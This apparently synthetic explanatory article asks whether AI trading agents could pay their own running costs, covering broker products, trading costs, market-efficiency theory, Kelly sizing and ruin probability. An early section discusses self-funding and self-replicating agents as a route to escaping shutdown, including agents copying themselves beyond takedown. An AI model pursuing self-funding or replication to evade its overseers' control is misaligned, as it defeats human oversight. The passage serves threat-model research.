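# Whether autonomous AI agents could profit from financial and crypto trading

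## What it would take for an agent to live off trading

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take a series of actions without a person approving each one. A trading agent uses its tools to buy and sell shares, cryptocurrencies or contracts based on them. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies market data, limits what the model may do and carries out its orders. Financial firms have run automated trading programs for decades, but those programs follow trading rules written by specialists. The newer agents run on general-purpose models that also write code and answer questions, and anyone with a brokerage account can now connect one.

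An AI agent's owner usually pays for the model's computation, the servers and the data. Trading could cover these running costs instead if the agent's trading income, after trading costs, exceeded them for long enough to keep it going.

### When an agent funds itself

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing, and can shut the agent down by revoking a password. At level 2, the agent holds and spends its own money, and its expected revenue covers its costs. At level 3, it can also copy itself onto new servers faster than anyone can take the copies down, and at level 4 it can also rewrite its own strategies and code. A self-funding agent is one that has reached level 2. It may still depend on a single hosting company, which can switch it off however much money it has.

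Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition as an inequality over some chosen period, such as a day or a week:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + servers + transaction fees + retries

Inference is the cost of model calls. Tools are paid services such as data feeds, servers include storage, and transaction fees are the charges for recording payments on a blockchain. Retries are the calls an agent wastes when something fails and it has to start again.

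When the inequality is applied to trading, revenue has to mean profit on trades, since the proceeds of a sale are mostly the agent's own capital coming back. Exchange fees grow with the amount traded, while the server bill stays the same even when the agent is idle. The inequality also concerns an average, so an agent with little capital can satisfy it and still go broke in a bad week. Qu and colleagues mention reserves to absorb such losses, but the inequality has no term for them.

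Qu and colleagues cite the developer MiniMax, which put the cost of running its M2.5 model at about one dollar an hour under certain configurations. Running it continuously would therefore cost about $24 a day, or $8,760 a year. They also warn that some popular agent frameworks use far more computation than this. An agent that runs once each morning to check a few prices would need only a fraction of it. The running cost therefore depends partly on the strategy, and one that requires constant monitoring has to earn more to cover its cost.

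### Why the question arises

Much of the interest in agents that could support themselves comes from research on AI systems that might operate outside anyone's control. Whoever pays for an agent can stop it by no longer paying, unless the agent earns enough to cover its own costs.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey from the academic research group Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), discusses "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and which possibly have access to crypto wallets, social media accounts and other outside tools. Someone might release such an agent on purpose, or an ordinary agent might escape its restrictions and copy itself. The survey cites evidence that such agents are becoming feasible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the length of task that leading agents can complete has doubled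 about every seven months since 2019. Other researchers showed that existing models could make a working copy of themselves on the same machine. Models were less successful at copying themselves onto outside servers. They could rent cloud machines and write self-spreading programs, but they did not complete the whole sequence of steps and had particular trouble with identity checks.

The survey's passage on these agents covers persistence and control but doesn't estimate what one could earn. Elsewhere, Allen and colleagues list as a misconception the idea that a crypto wallet makes an agent independent. They argue that a wallet lets software pay and receive money without a person clicking a button, but whoever operates the servers can still turn them off. Just as important here, an agent with a wallet still needs a source of income.

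Trading is an obvious candidate because a market will fill an order from anyone who can pay, while the alternatives need customers. Qu and colleagues describe a test on freelance projects in which a leading agent of the time completed 2.5 percent to a professional standard. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a freelancer still has to find clients and satisfy them. Qu and colleagues also cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, but it relied on a platform that paid for the traffic.

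*The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that conventional finance requires government identification, which software cannot obtain, while a blockchain requires only a pair of cryptographic keys, which software can generate instantly. Other traders could enter just as easily, however, and compete with the agent.

Trading agents are so far much more common than agents that fund themselves. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which classifies projects that combine AI agents with blockchains, places trading agents with limited permissions in one of its most crowded categories and agents that pay for their own operation out of blockchain revenue in one of its emptiest. The trading agents may still be profitable, since the owners of profitable agents have good reason to keep the profits and pay the server bills themselves.

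### Access is already ordinary

Until recently, connecting a language model to a live account took some programming. In June 2026 Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, launched Coinbase for Agents, which links a customer's AI assistant to their account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for assistants to operate other software. At launch an agent could trade cryptocurrencies and derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. *Coinbase Now Lets AI Agents Trade in Your Crypto Account* (Daodu, 2026) reports that a September update added US stocks, and that by October the approved assistants included ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Muse. In November the company opened its global derivatives to the agents of eligible customers outside the United States, according to *Coinbase Opens Deribit-Powered Perpetuals to AI Agents* (The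 Defiant, 2026).

An agent trading on Coinbase cannot pay for its own servers or model calls, because no tool in the product can withdraw money. A person has to move the money for it. The one exception is a payment of up to 5 USDC (a token worth one dollar) to an approved data provider, which lets the agent buy market research out of its profits. Customers can also choose to cap the size of each order and the total over any 24 hours, but there are no caps by default. Coinbase enforces the caps on its own servers, where no instruction to the model can change them.

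Stockbrokers have done the same. In May, Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own agents, at first only for shares. Each agent trades from a separate account, which holds only the money the customer chooses to put at risk, and Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for any losses. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes the next step, in late September, when the broker introduced built-in agents for all of its roughly 29 million customers. Customers choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models and give instructions in plain English, such as to check the market every morning or run a strategy overnight. By then, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents under the earlier version, and Robinhood put agents' activity at nearly 30 million transactions a day. That would be about 200 for each of those accounts, so the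 count probably includes much besides completed trades. Robinhood planned to charge the standard rate for model use, with one cheaper model free until the end of the year, and its executives expected the cost to be negligible for most transactions.

Many of these products are not fully autonomous. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes an approval step before each trade, which is on by default. Hong's (2026) *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* reports that Scalable Capital, a German bank with more than a million customers, requires users to approve every trade and bars assistants from making payments or withdrawals. When Coinbase tested the assistants, Claude asked for confirmation in the chat before placing an order, while ChatGPT placed it in one step.

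Some arrangements are less restrictive. The exchange Kraken lets a customer give an agent permission to start withdrawals as well as to trade. Coinbase also lets an agent connect to a self-custodial wallet, whose owner holds the keys, and use it to swap tokens and send funds. Qu and colleagues note that some sellers of model access accept cryptocurrency, as do some cloud services. An agent with such a wallet could in principle trade, collect the profit and pay for its computing without using a bank.

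### One trade, from order to profit

The simplest place for an agent to trade is a spot market, where the buyer pays now and owns the asset. If a token trades at about $2,000, the highest offer to buy might be $1,999 and the lowest offer to sell $2,001. The $2 gap, called the spread, goes to market makers, who are traders that continuously offer both to buy and to sell.

The agent sends a market order, an instruction to trade immediately at the best available price, for half a token. Sellers are offering only 0.3 of a token at $2,001, so the other 0.2 comes from the next seller, at $2,003.50. The agent pays $1,001, an average of $2,002 per token. The extra dollar per token above $2,001 is slippage, the amount by which an order moves the price against the person placing it. An exchange fee of 10 basis points (hundredths of a percent) would add another $1.00.

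By evening the token has risen 1 percent and trades around $2,020, so the agent has gained $10 on paper. To collect the gain, it has to sell at the lower side of the spread with the same slippage, which brings in $2,018 per token, or $1,009 for its half token. After a second fee of $1.01, the agent ends the day $5.99 ahead. Spread and slippage have each cost it $1, and fees have cost it $2.01.

So the price had to rise by about 0.4 percent before the agent made any money. If the price had not moved, the same pair of orders would have lost about $4. If the model costs $1 an hour, the agent needs four winning trades like this one every day, and no losing ones, to break even. It could try to avoid paying the spread by using a limit order, which trades only at a chosen price or better. But the order may never fill, or it may fill because the trader on the other side knows something the agent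 does not.

Leverage, holding a position larger than one's own capital, makes small accounts look more promising. The usual instrument in crypto markets is the perpetual future, a contract without an expiry date that tracks an asset's price. The agent might post $200 as margin, a security deposit, and hold a $1,000 position. A 1 percent rise still brings $10 before costs, which is now 5 percent of the agent's own money. Trading costs grow in the same proportion, so $4 in costs is 2 percent of the $200. Traders betting on a rise and those betting on a fall also make regular payments to one another, called funding, which keep the contract close to the spot price. At an assumed rate of 0.01 percent every eight hours, an agent on the paying side would lose 30 cents a day on this position.

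The greater danger is liquidation. A 20 percent fall would wipe out the $200, and the exchange would close the position somewhat earlier, while some margin remains to cover the loss. The agent would then have lost most or all of its deposit and would gain nothing from a later recovery, whereas an agent that had bought the token outright would still own it and could wait for the price to recover.

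Costs also depend on the venue. Coinbase and Kraken are centralised exchanges, which are companies that hold their customers' assets, match orders on their own servers and check their customers' identities. An on-chain exchange is a program on a blockchain that any wallet can use. Many of these programs are automated market makers, which trade from a pool of deposited assets at prices set by a formula, so that each additional unit costs the buyer more. The trader also pays the blockchain's network fee, which generally does not depend on the size of the trade. A 50-cent fee is 0.05 percent of a $1,000 trade but 5 percent of a $10 trade. Exchanges that don't check identity can therefore be expensive for an agent with very little money.

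### Making money, beating the market and covering costs

Reports of successful trading agents often don't distinguish between making money, beating the market, and covering the agent's running costs. Suppose an agent starts the month with $10,000 and the market rises 5 percent. The agent earns 6 percent after trading costs, or $600, which beats the market by $100. But running its model at a dollar an hour costs $720 over 30 days, so the agent loses $120 overall.

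An agent that starts the same month with $100,000 and returns just 1 percent earns $1,000 and has $280 left after paying its bill. Holding the market would have earned $5,000 with hardly any computation. In a month when the market falls 10 percent, an agent that loses only 4 percent beats it by 6 percentage points but still ends with less money than it started with.

Whether an agent has beaten the market also depends on how much risk it took. An agent that doubles its exposure with borrowed money will beat a rising market without any skill, but it will also lose more when the market falls. Investors therefore look for alpha, the return beyond what the risks taken would have earned anyway. An agent can pay for its servers without alpha, but its income then depends on those risks continuing to earn a return, and it still has to pay its bills in bad months. With enough capital it could get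 through those months, but it would then be living more off its capital than off its trading.

An account balance can show that an agent made money. Showing that it outperformed requires a benchmark of similar risk, and showing that it covered its operating costs requires a record of those costs, which is often missing. Qu and colleagues say the lack of tests that measure revenue and operating costs together makes it harder to judge whether any agent could support itself.

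## What economic theory predicts about trading profits

To earn alpha, meaning returns beyond the usual reward for taking risks, an agent generally has to buy assets for less than they are worth or sell them for more, while other traders look for the same opportunities. Economists have argued since the 1960s about how many of these opportunities remain.

### The efficient-market hypothesis

According to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices already reflect the available information. When news breaks that one company will buy another at a high price, traders buy the target's shares until they cost nearly as much as the offer, so anyone who reads the news later gains nothing by trading on it.

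In 1970 the economist Eugene Fama sorted tests of the efficient market hypothesis into three forms. In the weak form, prices reflect all the information in past prices, so nobody can earn alpha by studying charts. In the semi-strong form, they also reflect all other public information, such as news and company accounts. In the strong form, they reflect even private information, such as an executive's knowledge of an unannounced merger. The semi-strong form matters most here because language models are good at reading public documents. If it held exactly, an agent could understand every company filing perfectly and still have no edge (an average profit per dollar staked that comes from skill or position).

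The hypothesis is hard to test because a test has to compare a strategy's return with the return investors would require for taking its risk, and that takes a theory of how markets price risk. If the strategy earns more than the theory predicts, either the market is inefficient or the theory is wrong, and the data alone can't show which. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. For example, shares that are cheap relative to a company's book value have historically earned more than expensive ones. Fama and his colleague Kenneth French argued that the cheap shares carry an extra risk connected with financial distress. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) consider it more likely that investors overpay for companies that have grown quickly, because they expect the growth to continue. If Fama and French are right, an agent that bought cheap shares would earn no alpha,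 only payment for a risk that could eventually cause large losses.

### The arithmetic of active management

Traders as a group cannot beat the market, even if prices are badly wrong. Sharpe (1991) showed this in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* using only addition and division. Sharpe defined passive investors as those who hold every share in proportion to its weight in the market, and active investors as everyone else.

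Suppose passive investors own $40 million of a $100 million market and active investors own the other $60 million. If the market returns 8 percent over a year, or $8 million, the passive investors receive their proportional $3.2 million. That leaves $4.8 million for the active investors, which is also 8 percent. If the active investors spend 1.5 percent on research and trading, they keep 6.5 percent, while passive investors who spend 0.1 percent keep 7.9 percent.

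Some active investors can still beat the market. If skilled agents control $10 million of the active money and earn 14 percent before costs, the other $50 million earns only 6.8 percent. Sharpe accepts that professionals could beat the market as a group, provided that amateurs did badly enough to offset the professionals' extra returns. An agent therefore needs to find enough worse traders to cover its costs.

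Perpetual futures are worse for traders on average, because every dollar that one side of the contract gains comes from the other side. Traders' combined profit is therefore zero before fees and negative after them.

Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that Sharpe assumed a market that never changes. Companies issue and buy back shares, and index providers replace some companies with others. Passive investors have to trade each time, and active investors can sell to them at higher prices or buy from them at lower ones. Active investors as a group could therefore earn more than the market before costs. Sharpe mentioned this possibility in a footnote but assumed it away. These trades are another possible source of income for an AI agent, but it would have to compete for them with every other firm that knows when index funds must trade.

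### Who takes the other side

A seller's willingness to trade gives the buyer information about the asset. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) shows that under certain conditions this information is enough to stop trade altogether.

They illustrate the reasoning with an even one-dollar bet between two people. There are five possible signals about the outcome, and signal 3 has occurred. The first person knows only that it is 3 or 4, and the second knows only that it is 2 or 3. Each therefore expects to win two times in three, and both would bet if they relied only on their own evidence.

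More careful bettors would consider when the other person would accept. At signal 1, the second person would know that the evidence strongly favoured the first and would refuse. A first person who could not tell signal 1 from signal 2 should therefore refuse too, because the second person's acceptance would indicate signal 2, where the first loses three times in four. By the same logic, the second person should refuse when unable to tell signal 4 from signal 5. That leaves signal 3 as the only case in which both might accept. The true odds there are even, so anyone who even slightly dislikes risk would decline.

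The general theorem assumes that traders have already made every exchange they wanted to make for reasons other than new information, that they agree on how to interpret evidence, and that they all know that everyone is reasoning this way. Under those assumptions, new private information gives nobody a reason to trade. Real markets plainly have more trading than this. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, objects that the theorem assumes every trader can already calculate the correct price, and so does not explain how prices form. Even so, the theorem raises a practical question for any trader about why the other person wants to trade. A seller might need cash, want to reduce a risk or be mistaken, but might also know more than the buyer.

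Market makers face this problem all day, since they must quote prices before they know who will accept them. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, work out how they protect themselves. In their example, a share will turn out to be worth either $1 or $11. If the chances are equal, it is worth $6 on average. Let one customer in ten know the true value, while the other nine buy or sell at random for reasons of their own. The next customer is then an informed buyer with a probability of 5 percent and an uninformed buyer with a probability of 45 percent. A market maker breaks even at the selling price A where the expected loss to the first equals the expected gain from the second:

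0.05 × (11 − A) = 0.45 × (A − 6)

The market maker breaks even by selling at $6.50. At that price, it loses $4.50 to the one informed buyer in ten and recovers it from the nine uninformed buyers, who each overpay by 50 cents. The same calculation gives a buying price of $5.50. If two customers in ten are informed, the prices become $5 and $7, so the spread doubles from $1 to $2.

An agent with no special information is one of the uninformed customers. It pays $6.50 for something worth $6 on average, so it can expect to lose 50 cents. If it instead offered more attractive prices than the market maker, buying at $5.90 and selling at $6.10, it would lose an average of 40 cents per customer, because it would lose more to informed traders than it gained from uninformed ones. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that the offers other people accept are disproportionately the ones that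 turn out badly for whoever made them.

An informed agent would profit, but less with each trade. After one purchase at $6.50, the market maker values the share at $6.50 and raises the selling price to about $6.99. Glosten and Milgrom's informed traders include people who are merely very good at processing public information, which is the most plausible way for a language model to become an informed trader.

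### Why some profit has to remain

If prices reflected all information, traders could not recover the cost of research. They would stop doing it, prices would then reflect little information, and research would become profitable again. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) concluded in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that prices can only partly reflect information that is costly to obtain.

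In their model, traders choose between paying for information about an asset and relying on what its price reveals. The price is an imperfect guide, because it also moves with random changes in supply. As more traders pay, the price reveals more to those who did not, and the informed have fewer uninformed people to profit from. Traders keep joining the informed side until both choices are equally attractive. As long as some traders pay and others do not, the balance is:

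uncertainty given the price ÷ uncertainty given the research = e^(2ac)

Suppose the cost of research multiplied by a measure of how much traders dislike risk equals 0.1. A trader who relies on the price then faces about 22 percent more uncertainty, measured as the variance of the asset's return, than one who paid for the research. If the cost of research halves, the gap shrinks to about 11 percent. Cheaper research therefore makes prices more accurate and leaves less for each researcher to find.

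At this balance, the extra gains from research only cover its cost. An investor would want more, but a self-funding agent only needs to cover its costs. The model assumes that every trader pays the same price for research, so an agent with lower costs than its rivals could keep the difference. But an agent with little money earns less from the same discovery, and the analysis costs as much for a $100 position as for a $100,000 one.

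### Limits on arbitrage and on size

Knowing that a price is wrong does not guarantee a profit. Shleifer and Vishny imagine two identical contracts on German government bonds, one trading in London at 240,000 marks and the other in Frankfurt at 245,000. A trader buys in London and sells in Frankfurt, a form of arbitrage, and posts 6,500 marks as margin. If both prices move to 242,500, the trader collects 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader must immediately pay in another 5,000 marks. A trader without the money must close the position at a loss, even if the prices later converge.

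Professional arbitrageurs mostly trade other people's money, and their investors tend to withdraw it after losses, when the mispricing is largest. Shleifer and Vishny describe funds that bought American bank shares as they fell in 1990 and 1991. Many of these funds lost most of their money and had to sell before the recovery. An agent that trades its own money has no investors who can withdraw it, but it must pay for computing while it waits for prices to correct. Even the strategy of buying cheap shares beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in only about 60 percent of one-year periods.

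Shleifer and Vishny also considered whether millions of small traders could correct prices together, each risking too little to run out of money. They rejected the idea because small traders typically lacked the necessary knowledge. Cheap, capable agents make that objection weaker than it was in 1997. But if millions of small traders had that knowledge, they would have to share the profits.

Some traders with little capital have found a way to avoid waiting for prices to correct. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, by Ljungqvist and Qian, describes traders who spent heavily on identifying overvalued companies, then published their evidence, which corrected the prices and earned them a profit. An agent could do similar research, but it would need other investors to believe its findings.

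Too much capital causes a different problem. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) explains how fund managers could be skilled even if their investors earn no more than the market. A fund that does well attracts more money. Its trades become large enough to move prices against it, and it has more cash than it can invest in its best ideas. Money keeps coming in until new investors can no longer expect to beat the market, and the manager collects the value of the skill through fees.

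Suppose a manager beats the market by 5 percent before costs, and costs equal 1 percent of the fund for every $10 million in it. After costs, a $10 million fund earns $400,000 more than the market. A $25 million fund earns $625,000 more, the most this skill can produce, and a $50 million fund only matches the market. A small agent has low trading costs relative to its account because its orders hardly move prices, but success with a small account would not show that it could manage a large one.

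In a 2002 working paper, Berk and Green found the data consistent with 80 percent of active managers having enough skill to earn back their fees. This estimate depends on their model, and Farnsworth (2025) argues in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* that the model incorrectly accounts for changes in a fund's size caused by its investment returns.

### How quickly discoveries fade

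McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 variables that earlier studies had found to predict which shares would outperform others. Returns from trading on these variables were 26 percent lower in data from outside the original studies' samples, and 58 percent lower after publication. A strategy that earned 10 percent a year in the original study would earn 7.4 percent outside the sample and 4.2 percent after publication.

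The first decline is an upper limit on how much of the original result came from data mining, in which researchers search so many patterns that some look good by chance. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the strategy and traded on it. More than two-fifths of the original return survived, and returns were higher in shares that are hard to trade and have large price swings unrelated to the wider market. Shleifer and Vishny's theory predicts that mispricing lasts longest in such shares because betting against it is risky. An agent and its competitors can all find the 97 strategies in the published literature.

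### When every agent can rent the same model

A new model might read company reports better than most analysts. The first agent to use it could profit, but anyone else can rent the same model at the same price. Agents that give it the same report will often reach the same conclusion and compete to buy first, until the gain barely covers the cost of the analysis. Grossman and Stiglitz also predict that there is little trading when nearly everyone is informed, because few people still disagree about the price. A better model therefore helps an agent mainly while its rivals still use worse ones.

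This argument is most convincing for large companies and major cryptocurrencies, where professional firms trade constantly and much of the important information is public. Even there, two agents with the same model may have different data, instructions and speed. These differences can give one agent a lasting edge, but established firms can afford more such advantages than an agent that is struggling to pay for its servers.

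The theories also don't predict how long prices take to adjust. Shleifer and Vishny thought investors acted on an anomaly only long after it was published, which would give an early user of a new model time to earn something. Agents that can read and test new research overnight would probably shorten that delay.

The argument is weakest in small markets. A firm that pays an analyst $200,000 a year needs to earn about $550 a day from the analyst's work. An agent that costs $24 a day to run could cover its costs in a market that offered only $50 a day in profit, which a large firm would have little reason to notice. Two such agents could split that profit and get $25 each, but if a third joined and they shared it equally, all three would lose money. Agents would have the best prospects in markets with many uninformed customers and few professionals, since Grossman and Stiglitz find that more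 random trading supports more informed traders.

Small markets can also be more dangerous. Glosten and Milgrom suggest that spreads are wider for small companies, where insiders may own a larger share, and for companies that publish little information, where insiders have a greater advantage. An agent may buy a stock that seems underpriced from an insider who has better information. To profit, it needs to find pricing errors that are larger than the spread and that better-informed traders haven't deliberately left. Prediction markets offer some of the clearest measurements of how often such errors occur, because prices can eventually be compared with the outcome.

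## How much capital an agent would need, and how likely it is to go broke

An agent with a real edge can still fail to pay its bills if it has too little money to trade with. Call that money its bankroll, K, and suppose it earns a yearly return r after trading costs. The agent's income is then K × r. To cover a yearly running cost of C, it needs

K ≥ C ÷ r

An agent that costs $10 a day to run costs $3,650 a year, so to break even it needs $73,000 in capital if it earns 5 percent a year, or $18,250 if it earns 20 percent. At a dollar an hour, the figure MiniMax gave for its model, it would need $175,200 or $43,800 at the same returns. With only $1,000 in capital, the $10-a-day agent would have to earn 365 percent a year to break even.

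Any income counts, including interest from lending out idle assets. The formula assumes that r stays the same as the bankroll grows, which is unlikely in a small market. If r is zero or negative, no bankroll is large enough. *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared agents running on different models, with different amounts of capital and at different trading frequencies. Capital and frequency mattered only because they magnified or eroded the value of the agent's decisions. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose assets poorly, and GLM-4.7 timed its trades badly.

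### What each decision costs

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) has some of the most useful figures on what an agent's decisions cost. The researchers work at the DX Research Group, a laboratory that runs trading agents for the public. They took 416 situations its agents had faced and had several models decide again what to do. All 416 decisions cost $8.25 with qwen3.7-plus and $203.61 with claude-fable-5, or about 2 cents and 49 cents each. The researchers found no measurable difference in the quality of the decisions.

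Crypto markets never close, so an agent that decides every 15 minutes makes 35,040 decisions a year. The table shows the yearly cost at that pace and slower ones.

| Schedule | Decisions a year | qwen3.7-plus | claude-fable-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 15 minutes | 35,040 | $695 | $17,150 |
| Every hour | 8,760 | $174 | $4,288 |
| Every 4 hours | 2,190 | $43 | $1,072 |
| Once a day | 365 | $7 | $179 |

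At the fastest pace, an agent with $10,000 has to earn about 7 percent a year to pay for the cheaper model and about 170 percent to pay for the more expensive one. An agent with $1 million would have to earn only 1.7 percent a year to pay for the more expensive model.

Prices have fallen since the replay. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the current model at $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens, 20 percent less than Fable 5.1. If the original Fable 5 cost the same as Fable 5.1, the 49-cent decision would now cost 39 cents, and deciding every 15 minutes for a year would cost about $13,700.

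A second estimate uses token counts from *LiveOption* (2026), a test of agents that trade options. One of its models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged 7,924 input and 3,861 output tokens per call. A Fable 5.2 call of the same length would cost 22 cents, or about $7,600 a year at one call every 15 minutes. The two estimates differ by almost a factor of two, mainly because call length depends on the model and the harness. At either rate, an agent would spend most or all of a $10,000 bankroll on calls within about a year.

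Some designs also make several calls per decision. *MemTrial* (2026), for example, generates eight drafts of each portfolio decision. But an agent that trades once a day could send work that can wait through batch processing, which Anthropic priced at half the standard rate for Claude Mythos 5.1.

Paying for more reasoning doesn't necessarily improve returns. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three inexpensive models rank 100 American stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024. A simulated portfolio bought the ten highest-ranked stocks and bet against the ten lowest. They then raised the models' reasoning effort and kept everything else the same. None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain after trading costs, although most estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. In a repeated test with DeepSeek, the portfolio earned about 9 basis points a day less with some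 reasoning than with none.

Ranking all 100 stocks cost between 2 and 7 cents a day, less than a tenth of a basis point of a $10,000 bankroll, so an agent that trades this slowly can easily afford its model. But 13 of the 18 portfolios that used little or no reasoning lost money on average, even before subtracting the model's cost.

### Writing a program and leaving it to run

An agent can reduce its costs further by not calling the model for every decision. *Trade in Minutes! Rationality-Driven Agentic System for Quantitative Financial Trading* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) identifies the need for continuous model calls as a constraint on current trading agents. *AgenticAITA* (Letteri, 2026) describes a system in which an ordinary program monitors the market and calls the model only when price behavior is statistically unusual.

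The model could also write the whole strategy as a program that trades without it, so making decisions every 15 minutes would cost no more than making them once a day. If the agent pays $10 a month for a small server and $20 a month for the model to review and revise the program, its yearly cost is $360. It would need $7,200 to break even at a 5 percent return, or $1,800 at 20 percent.

The program might also perform at least as well. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a simple trend-following rule made more money than each of the six language-model agents it was compared with. But anyone can run a simple rule, so the agent would have to keep finding new strategies as the old ones stopped working. That search could cost much more than $20 a month.

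### How much to stake

Even an agent with a good average return can go broke if it stakes too much. Suppose it can repeatedly make an even-money bet that it wins 52 percent of the time. Staking its whole bankroll on every bet gives the highest average profit, but the first loss leaves the agent with nothing.

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed choosing the stake that makes the bankroll grow fastest over a long series of bets. Suppose a bet wins b dollars per dollar staked with probability p and loses the stake with probability q. An agent that stakes a fraction f of its bankroll has an average growth rate per bet of

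g = p × ln(1 + bf) + q × ln(1 − f)

The logarithms account for compounding, in which a 50 percent loss takes a 100 percent gain to recover. Growth is highest when

f = p − q ÷ b

For the 52 percent bet, this Kelly fraction is 0.52 − 0.48, or 4 percent. An agent with $10,000 would stake $400, for an average profit of $16 and typical growth of about $8. If it staked $800, the average profit would rise to $32, but typical growth would fall to about zero. A few very lucky sequences of bets would account for the high average, while most bankrolls would stay about the same or shrink.

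An asset's price can move by any amount, so for trading the question is how large a position to hold relative to the bankroll. Let μ be the strategy's average yearly return above the risk-free rate and σ its volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly returns. If the position is L times the bankroll, growth above the risk-free rate is approximately

g = Lμ − L²σ² ÷ 2

The best leverage is μ ÷ σ², which produces the highest possible growth rate, ½ × (μ ÷ σ)². This is half the square of the Sharpe ratio, μ ÷ σ. For instance, a stock index that returns 6 percent above the risk-free rate with 15 percent volatility has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4.

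A strategy with an average return of 20 percent and volatility of 40 percent has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and a Kelly leverage of 1.25, ignoring interest on cash. At that leverage, the average return is 25 percent, but the median account grows at only 12.5 percent. The $10-a-day agent needs $14,600 based on the average return but $29,200 based on the median growth rate, and with less than $29,200 its bankroll will typically shrink. If volatility doubles and the average return stays the same, the Kelly position falls to a quarter of its size. The agents that Barton and colleagues studied, however, chose the same median leverage in calm and turbulent markets.

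Even the Kelly stake involves large losses along the way. Under the same assumptions, and before running costs, the chance that a bankroll ever falls to a fraction x of its starting value is x. An agent at full Kelly has a 50 percent chance of losing half its money at some point and a 10 percent chance of losing nine-tenths of it. At half Kelly the chance is x³, which lowers those figures to 12.5 percent and 0.1 percent and reduces growth by only a quarter. *Probability distribution of drawdowns in risky investments* also derives a power law for drawdowns, which are falls from an account's highest point to a later low, and treats full Kelly as the most aggressive strategy.

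An agent could also size its bets by the loss it can tolerate. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) finds the bets that make a bankroll grow fastest within a risk limit, such as a chance below 10 percent of ever losing more than 30 percent of the starting bankroll. In the simple model above, an agent under that limit could stake at most about 27 percent of the Kelly amount, and its bankroll would grow at a little under half the maximum rate.

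Staking too much is worse than staking too little. An agent gets three-quarters of the maximum growth whether it stakes half the Kelly amount or one and a half times that amount, but the larger stake brings much larger swings. At twice the Kelly amount, growth falls to zero, and beyond that the typical bankroll shrinks even though every trade has a positive average profit. An agent that overestimates its average return by a factor of two will unknowingly stake twice the Kelly amount.

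An agent can easily misjudge its average return. After a year of trading with 40 percent volatility, its estimate has a standard error of about 40 percentage points, so it cannot distinguish a 20 percent return from zero. Betting half the amount that the Kelly formula recommends leaves some room for error.

### The chance of going broke

A Kelly bettor stakes less after each loss, so in theory its bankroll never reaches zero. An agent that has to pay for its servers can still go broke, because the bill stays the same when the bankroll shrinks.

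Suppose an agent starts with K dollars and keeps its positions at the same dollar size. It makes an average yearly profit of m dollars after running costs, with a yearly volatility of s dollars. To lose $20,000, it must first lose $10,000 and then lose another $10,000. If its prospects never change, each of those losses has the same probability, so the chance of losing everything is that probability squared. The chance of ruin, P, therefore falls exponentially as K increases. It must also equal its own average over the next moment's gains and losses, which requires

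m × P′ + ½ × s² × P″ = 0

Here P′ and P″ are the first and second derivatives of P with respect to K. Ruin is certain at K = 0, and with a positive m it becomes ever less likely as K grows, so the solution is

chance of ruin = exp(−2mK ÷ s²)

Suppose an agent uses the strategy with a 20 percent average return and 40 percent volatility, starts with $10,000, and has running costs of $1,000 a year. Its average trading profit is $2,000 a year, so m is $1,000 and s is $4,000. The exponent is −1.25, which gives the agent a 29 percent chance of eventually going broke. If m is zero or negative, the agent is certain to go broke eventually.

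The same strategy and running costs give very different results with other bankrolls, if each agent starts with a position equal to its bankroll:

| Bankroll | Average profit after running costs | Yearly volatility | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $0 | $2,000 | Certain |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 | 29% |
| $20,000 | $3,000 | $8,000 | 15% |
| $40,000 | $7,000 | $16,000 | 11% |

The agent with $10,000 can't make itself safer by trading smaller positions. If it halved them, its average trading profit would only just cover its costs, and ruin would become certain. If it doubled them, the chance of ruin would rise to 39 percent. The safest size is the one at which the average trading profit is twice the running cost, which is where this agent already is. At that size the formula simplifies to

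chance of ruin = exp(−K × S² ÷ 2C)

where S is the Sharpe ratio. To keep the chance of ruin down to 5 percent, an agent with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 24 years of running costs in its bankroll. For the $10-a-day agent, that is about $87,500. With a Sharpe ratio of 1 it needs about $21,900, and with a ratio of 2 about $5,500, though it may need leverage to reach the right position size.

Ruin can also take a long time. The agent with a 29 percent chance of eventual ruin has a less than 1 percent chance of going broke in the first year, a 13 percent chance within five years and a 20 percent chance within ten. An otherwise identical agent that makes no profit after costs is certain to go broke eventually, but has a 57 percent chance of lasting ten years. Surviving for a few months is therefore very weak evidence that an agent can support itself.

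### When the assumptions fail

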